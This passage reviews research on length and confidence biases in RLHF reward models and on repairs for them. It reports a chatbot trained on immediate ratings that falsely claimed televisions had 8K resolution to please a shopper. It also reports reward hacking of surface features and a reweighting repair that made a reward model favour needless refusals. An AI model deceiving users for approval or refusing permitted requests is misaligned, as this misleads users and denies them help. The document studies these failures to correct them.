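A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what can happen when a chatbot learns from such judgments. A simulated shopper asked the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the shopper, and buying a product without the required feature was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product earned the maximum of 1.

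When the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, the shopper's satisfaction rose during training, but the average value of the purchases fell so far that the shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, although neither did. When the simulated rater saw the outcome of the purchase before judging, satisfaction and value both rose.

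The shopper wanted the same things in both cases and lacked only information. A language model played both the shopper and the rater, so the experiment cannot show how often real people make this mistake. It does show that rewarding immediate approval can make a chatbot worse at serving the user's purpose. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who did better with the chatbot trained on outcomes and were more satisfied with it.

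*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people through two weeks of ordinary chatbot use. A browser extension prompted them to rate conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel, and to rate them again when a related email appeared. They rated 71 conversations twice, 44 hours apart on average, and lowered their trust rating for 32 and raised it for 8.

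Relying on a ChatGPT answer, one participant had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence before a colleague pointed out that the policy no longer existed. Checking could also raise a rating, as when another participant read several research papers after a conversation and then scored its accuracy and relevance higher.

The drop in trust suggests that some first impressions fade with use, but the evidence is weak. The drop was barely significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of five dimensions tested. If most first ratings were near the top of the scale, they also had more room to fall than to rise. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not measure whether long or confident answers lost more trust than others, so their result does not directly test these preferences.

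### Why choices alone cannot settle it

More preference labels would not resolve the question, for a reason that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out formally. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

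$$\pi = p(R).$$

Their first theorem states that for any behaviour π and any reward function *R*, some planner maps *R* to π. The one-line proof uses the planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any account of what someone wants.

A simplified version for preference labels shows the difficulty. Let *v* be how much raters truly value a longer answer, and *b* the effect of any error that makes them choose it. The labels reveal only the sum. For the WebGPT data,

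$$v + b = 0.23.$$

Raters may value length at 0.23 and make no error, or they may be indifferent to length and favor it by 0.23 only because they are hurried. They may even dislike length (*v* = −0.20) and overrate it by 0.43, which also gives 0.23.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd: that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, that they are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do at every moment, or that they want the opposite of what they do and fail every time. These count as simple because each takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

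A realistic account must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably more complex. This last step is an informal argument, which the paper labels a conjecture. The formal results also assume a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward function, take little code.

People often agree about whether someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation cannot supply these assumptions, but once people accept one, evidence can help them judge whether a preference is a mistake.

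| Evidence | Standard it informs | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks and safety reviews | Truth and safety | People want answers that are true and safe |
| Task outcomes | Purpose | The researcher has identified the user's goal |
| Reconsidered judgments | Reflection | The later judgment is better than the first |

The first assumption is easy to accept when a programmer wants working code. If a hurried rater chooses a confident wrong answer and rejects it after a fact-check, few people would say the first choice showed what the rater really wanted. If the rater chooses a long, accurate answer, there are no factual errors to find, so any argument that the choice was a mistake has to be based on the user's goal or on what the rater thinks later.

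People's later judgments depend on how they are asked to reconsider. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed people's reports of their own values, and another study in which some people changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. A rater who reconsiders a long answer after trying to use it may therefore reach a different verdict from one who reads it again. Researchers who appeal to reflection have to specify which kind they mean.

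## What each origin implies for repair

A developer can try to remove a length or confidence bias by changing the raters' work, the pairs they judge, the training or the backbone. The table shows which repair suits each origin.

| Origin | Repair | Result if the diagnosis is right | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' settled tastes | A decision about whose judgment counts | The skew persists when raters have more time and better tools, but may change when other people judge | The developer mistakes hurried errors for what people want |
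| Raters' shortcuts | More time, fact-checking tools and expertise | The same pairs get new labels with less skew | Labels cost more and the skew stays |
| Confounded pairs | More pairs in which the shorter or less confident answer is better | The reward model stops rewarding padding but still rewards useful detail | If raters like length itself, the reward model still learns to reward it |
| Errors of learning | Changed training, or added pairs | The bonus falls to the size the labels support | The reward model loses a preference that raters really hold |
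| The backbone | Another backbone | The bias changes although the labels and training stay the same | The bias returns from the labels, and the new backbone may add others |

When a bias reflects raters' settled tastes, the developer needs to decide what the reward model should favor before doing any technical work. If raters disagree, as they did over bullet points in Community Alignment, collecting more labels cannot settle which group a single score should serve. A developer who decides to override the raters' preference can subtract a penalty from the score, as Shapira and colleagues propose for agreement with false beliefs.

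### Better tools for raters

Developers can clean up labels after collecting them, for instance by filtering out suspect pairs, or they can improve the rating itself, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested the second option by having the same raters label three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, then training a reward model with each set.

The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it to 71.4. Labels from raters who had guidelines and a description of what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and those from raters who also had search engines and leading language models raised it to 74.2. Before relabelling, the three data sets had produced reward models that scored within 0.6 points of one another, so differences between the sets are unlikely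 to explain the gain from the tools.

The experiment is good evidence that tools can make labels more useful, but weaker evidence about shortcuts, because its reported results don't show whether the preference for length or confidence fell. The raters could also consult language models, so some of the improvement may reflect those models' judgments.

Another repair is to change which pairs raters see. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) proposes a way to choose the most informative comparisons when the budget for labels is small. But a comparison can be informative about which answer is better without separating length from quality. To address this confounding, a developer would have to seek out good short answers and poor long ones.

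### Length balancing in ChatGLM

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early commercial example, Zhipu AI's assistant ChatGLM. The team had about 222,000 human comparisons and thought that people's liking for long, well-structured answers had biased these comparisons. They balanced the pairs by length, much as Singhal and colleagues did.

Hou and colleagues noted that balancing within narrower bands of length difference removes more of the bias, but acknowledged that some remained. PPO lengthened the larger ChatGLM model's answers from an average of 306 tokens to 380, but shortened the smaller model's from 255 to 237. DPO lengthened both models' answers by more than 100 tokens.

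These figures do not show whether balancing helped, because Hou and colleagues did not report a comparison with an unbalanced reward model. Some of the added length may also have been useful. People preferred the larger model's answers from after PPO in 30% of comparisons and its answers from before PPO in 15%, with the rest tied. If people do like longer answers, balancing overrides their preference, and in Singhal and colleagues' experiments it also reduced accuracy.

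The ChatGLM team made a second correction during PPO, subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from each answer's score. This helped stabilise training, but it cannot weaken a length bonus because it lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

### Training on ties

One repair for errors of learning is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good options with a randomly chosen winner, as in the earlier hotel experiment. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya et al.) explains why adding more ordinary data may not have the same effect. If length correlates with quality in the first 100,000 pairs, it will also do so in the next 100,000 from the same source.

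Let *m* be the difference between the scores of the two tied answers. Averaged over both possible winners, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training on ties pushes the scores together. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to *m* tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the score difference. A tie with a difference of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a difference of 0.5. A developer can score a large pool of candidate ties and train only on those with the largest differences.

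Moya and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model trained by DPO. In the hotel task, with the correlation reversed as before, the model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time after training with 500 randomly chosen ties, and 92.1% of the time after training with the 500 ties that had the largest score differences.

A second task paired safe answers with unsafe ones. The safe answer was always the preferred one, and during training it usually contained more emojis. When the researchers reversed that emoji pattern in the test, accuracy was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with selected ones.

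Applying the method to length is harder, because someone has to know that the two answers are equally good. Removing 200 words, unlike removing emojis, may change an answer's substance. If a developer labels a detailed answer and its shortened version as equal, training will teach the reward model to ignore the missing details, even if users needed them. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties and how many to use.

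### Why a successful repair does not identify the origin

Suppose a reward model adds 0.60 to the score of a longer answer, and the labels support 0.23 of that. A penalty of 0.60 cancels the whole bonus, and it would do so whether the labels supported all of it or it came entirely from the backbone, so the penalty's success doesn't show where the bias came from. Training on ties has the same limitation, because it can remove a preference that raters hold as well as one that arose from faulty learning.

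Intervening on only one origin is more informative. For example, the developer could have raters judge the same pairs again with more time, then retrain the reward model on the new judgments without changing anything else. If the length bonus fell, the original raters' haste must have contributed to it.

Even then, the size of the fall would not measure how much of the length bonus came from the raters. Training might multiply any length preference in the labels by 2.6, turning 0.23 into 0.60. Removing the 0.23 from the labels would then remove the entire bonus, although training had added more than half of it.

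### A penalty on wanted detail

Suppose a user asks how to appeal a parking fine. One answer says to write to the council. A longer answer adds the deadline, the evidence to enclose and what to do if the council refuses. Raters choose the longer answer, and the reward model learns a length bonus. The developer sees the assistant's answers growing, assumes training has exaggerated the raters' preference, and subtracts a length penalty from the reward. The assistant's answers become shorter but no longer mention the deadline.

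The table suggests several checks the developer could have made first. Raters with more time would still choose the longer answer, so haste does not explain the choice. Users who sent their appeals could say whether they needed the deadline. If they did, the longer answer was also better for their purpose.

The developer could next ask raters to compare the detailed answer with a padded version and with a concise version that keeps the deadline. If raters reject the padding but the reward model rewards it, new pairs that separate padding from detail would be a better repair than a general length penalty. If the reward model still gave length more weight than the new labels supported, the developer could add ties between concise and padded answers. If the problem persisted, the developer could train another backbone on the same pairs.

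*Reward Bias Substitution* describes experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) that compare a uniform length correction with one that depends on the prompt. For the uniform correction, they balanced the reward model's training data by length. PPO then produced answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before PPO. GPT-4o preferred these answers in 25% of comparisons and rejected them in 45%. Bu and colleagues then gave length a weight that varied with the prompt. Answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 under the ordinary reward model, and GPT-4o preferred them in 37% of comparisons and rejected them in 28%. Shorter answers were not always worse, though each result comes from a single run.

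A developer whose length penalty has made answers worse can try smaller ones. If some smaller penalty gives better answers than no penalty, the original was too strong. If none does, the extra length was probably useful. This test needs a measure of quality other than the reward model's own score.

### Shorter answers that became less accurate

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested a length penalty in a full training run. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They scored the answers with one of the Skywork-V2 reward models and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

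| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence on those questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But the model became more confident on the trivia questions and got fewer of them right. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Training without a penalty had not caused these problems, so the penalty must have.

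The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because optimisation now favours one surface feature instead of another. Earlier work found that language models can hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain, while reward models score hedged answers lower. A length penalty further rewards the language model for dropping the hedging.

Overconfidence increased, but mostly because accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, with confidence rising 4 points and accuracy falling 15. The hedging explanation accounts more easily for the rise in confidence than for the fall in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the change, and they did not count refusals, which would also lower accuracy.

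Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was also little growth in length to correct. A cap of 256 tokens during training may have prevented more growth. Both penalties made the average answer shorter than it was before training, and neither improved trivia accuracy. The experiment may therefore show what happens when a developer penalises harmless length.

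The accuracy estimate for the strongest penalty is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. A test of sycophancy found no significant change. The experiment shows that a length penalty can damage other qualities, but it used only one language model and one reward model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### What a fixed test set misses

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers. After a repair, the developer checks whether the reward model's scores still depend on length and whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But optimisation then changes which answers the language model gives, and its effect on other qualities depends on how those qualities correlate with length in the language model's own answers.

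A simple case makes this precise. Suppose that the features of the starting model's answers follow bell curves and the reward score is a weighted sum of those features. If a repair removes a length bonus *b*, the formula in *Reward Bias Substitution* for the optimised model implies that the average of any other feature changes by

$$-\beta b\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{feature},\text{length}),$$

where β is the strength of optimisation and the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Measure each feature on a scale where its standard deviation is 1, and let β = 1 and *b* = 0.6. If confidence has a correlation of −0.5 with length, removing the bonus raises average confidence by 0.3. If accuracy has a correlation of +0.5 with length, the same repair lowers average accuracy by 0.3.

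In this example, removing the length bonus does not change the reward for confidence. The bonus had favoured longer, more hedged answers, so removing it leaves less to offset that reward. The table shows the possible outcomes when accuracy stands for true quality.

| In the starting model's answers | Length unrelated to confidence | Length related to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are less accurate | Accuracy rises and confidence stays the same | Accuracy rises but confidence also changes |
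| Longer answers are more accurate | Accuracy falls and confidence stays the same | Accuracy falls and confidence also changes |

Any of these four outcomes can occur with the same reward model, repair and test set, so the test scores can be identical in all four cases. The paper proves that this holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. A test set sampled from the starting model would reveal the relevant correlations, but standard benchmarks use a fixed set of answers from other sources.

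Such correlations exist in real answers. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, although the researchers did not test one in this analysis.

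To tell whether a repair removed a bias or shifted it to another feature, a developer has to optimise the same starting model twice, once with the original reward model and once with the repaired one. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether true quality improved and whether other features changed. The researchers recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting models from different families. A short training run or best-of-*N* selection can produce the answers to compare. The comparison can only rule out changes in the features the developer measured.

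The developer should also report the spread of the scores, because a repair that shrinks every score difference weakens policy optimisation without changing the rankings.

### What 30 published repairs measured

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported all the evidence needed to certify success. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only when the researchers retested the methods. Another 12 reported better answers after optimisation but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of optimised answers.

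Some of the 30 repairs may still be useful, because certified success requires quality to improve with no change in any other unwanted feature. A developer might reasonably accept slightly more formatting in exchange for much better accuracy.

To repair a style bias, Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted Skywork pairs. This greatly reduced the bias but also lowered accuracy by about 44 points on the easy comparisons that test responses to safety-related prompts. The new weights reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model rewarded length less but needless refusals more.

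The researchers also retested two published length corrections on five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers. One correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve to the relation between length and score, then subtracts it from the score. Across answers to different prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-*N* selection compares, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, the four newer reward models tended to favour shorter answers.

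On general questions, answers chosen with this correction lost slightly more often than they won for two of the five reward models, won slightly more often for two others, and roughly tied for the fifth. On school mathematics, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The second correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes a pattern associated with length from the reward model's internal state. It weakened the same-prompt correlation for all five models on general questions and improved the chosen answers for four. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison also helped develop the method, so an independent test would be useful.

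### Better rating or better training at equal cost

No published study appears to have compared better rating with better training at equal cost. One difficulty is that the link between label quality and the final model's performance is unclear, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025).

The closest comparison is between sources of labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30 and an AI-labelled pair cost one or two cents, depending on the task. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 AI-labelled pairs.

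At every budget up to $1,000, training on AI-labelled data gave results at least as good as training on human-labelled data. When Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on human labels, two of three language models surpassed their best results with AI labels on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. Another AI model judged the answers, and they did not test for length or confidence bias. The AI labels may therefore have done well partly because the labelling model and the judge had similar preferences.

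Which pairs people label may matter more than how many they label. *RLTHF* (2025) added human labels to a selected 6–7% of pairs in otherwise AI-labelled data, trained a reward model, and used it to relabel the whole dataset. Language models trained on the relabelled data beat those trained entirely on human labels, as well as those for which people had labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs. But the comparison with random selection also changed how the labels were processed, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the choice of pairs.

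A budget of $13,000 buys 10,000 ordinary comparisons at $1.30 each, but only 1,000 if careful fact-checking raises the price to $13. A direct test could train one reward model on the careful labels and another on somewhat fewer than 10,000 ordinary ones, and spend the savings on ties or other changes to training. Researchers would then optimise the same language model with each reward model and measure the accuracy, length and confidence of the answers.
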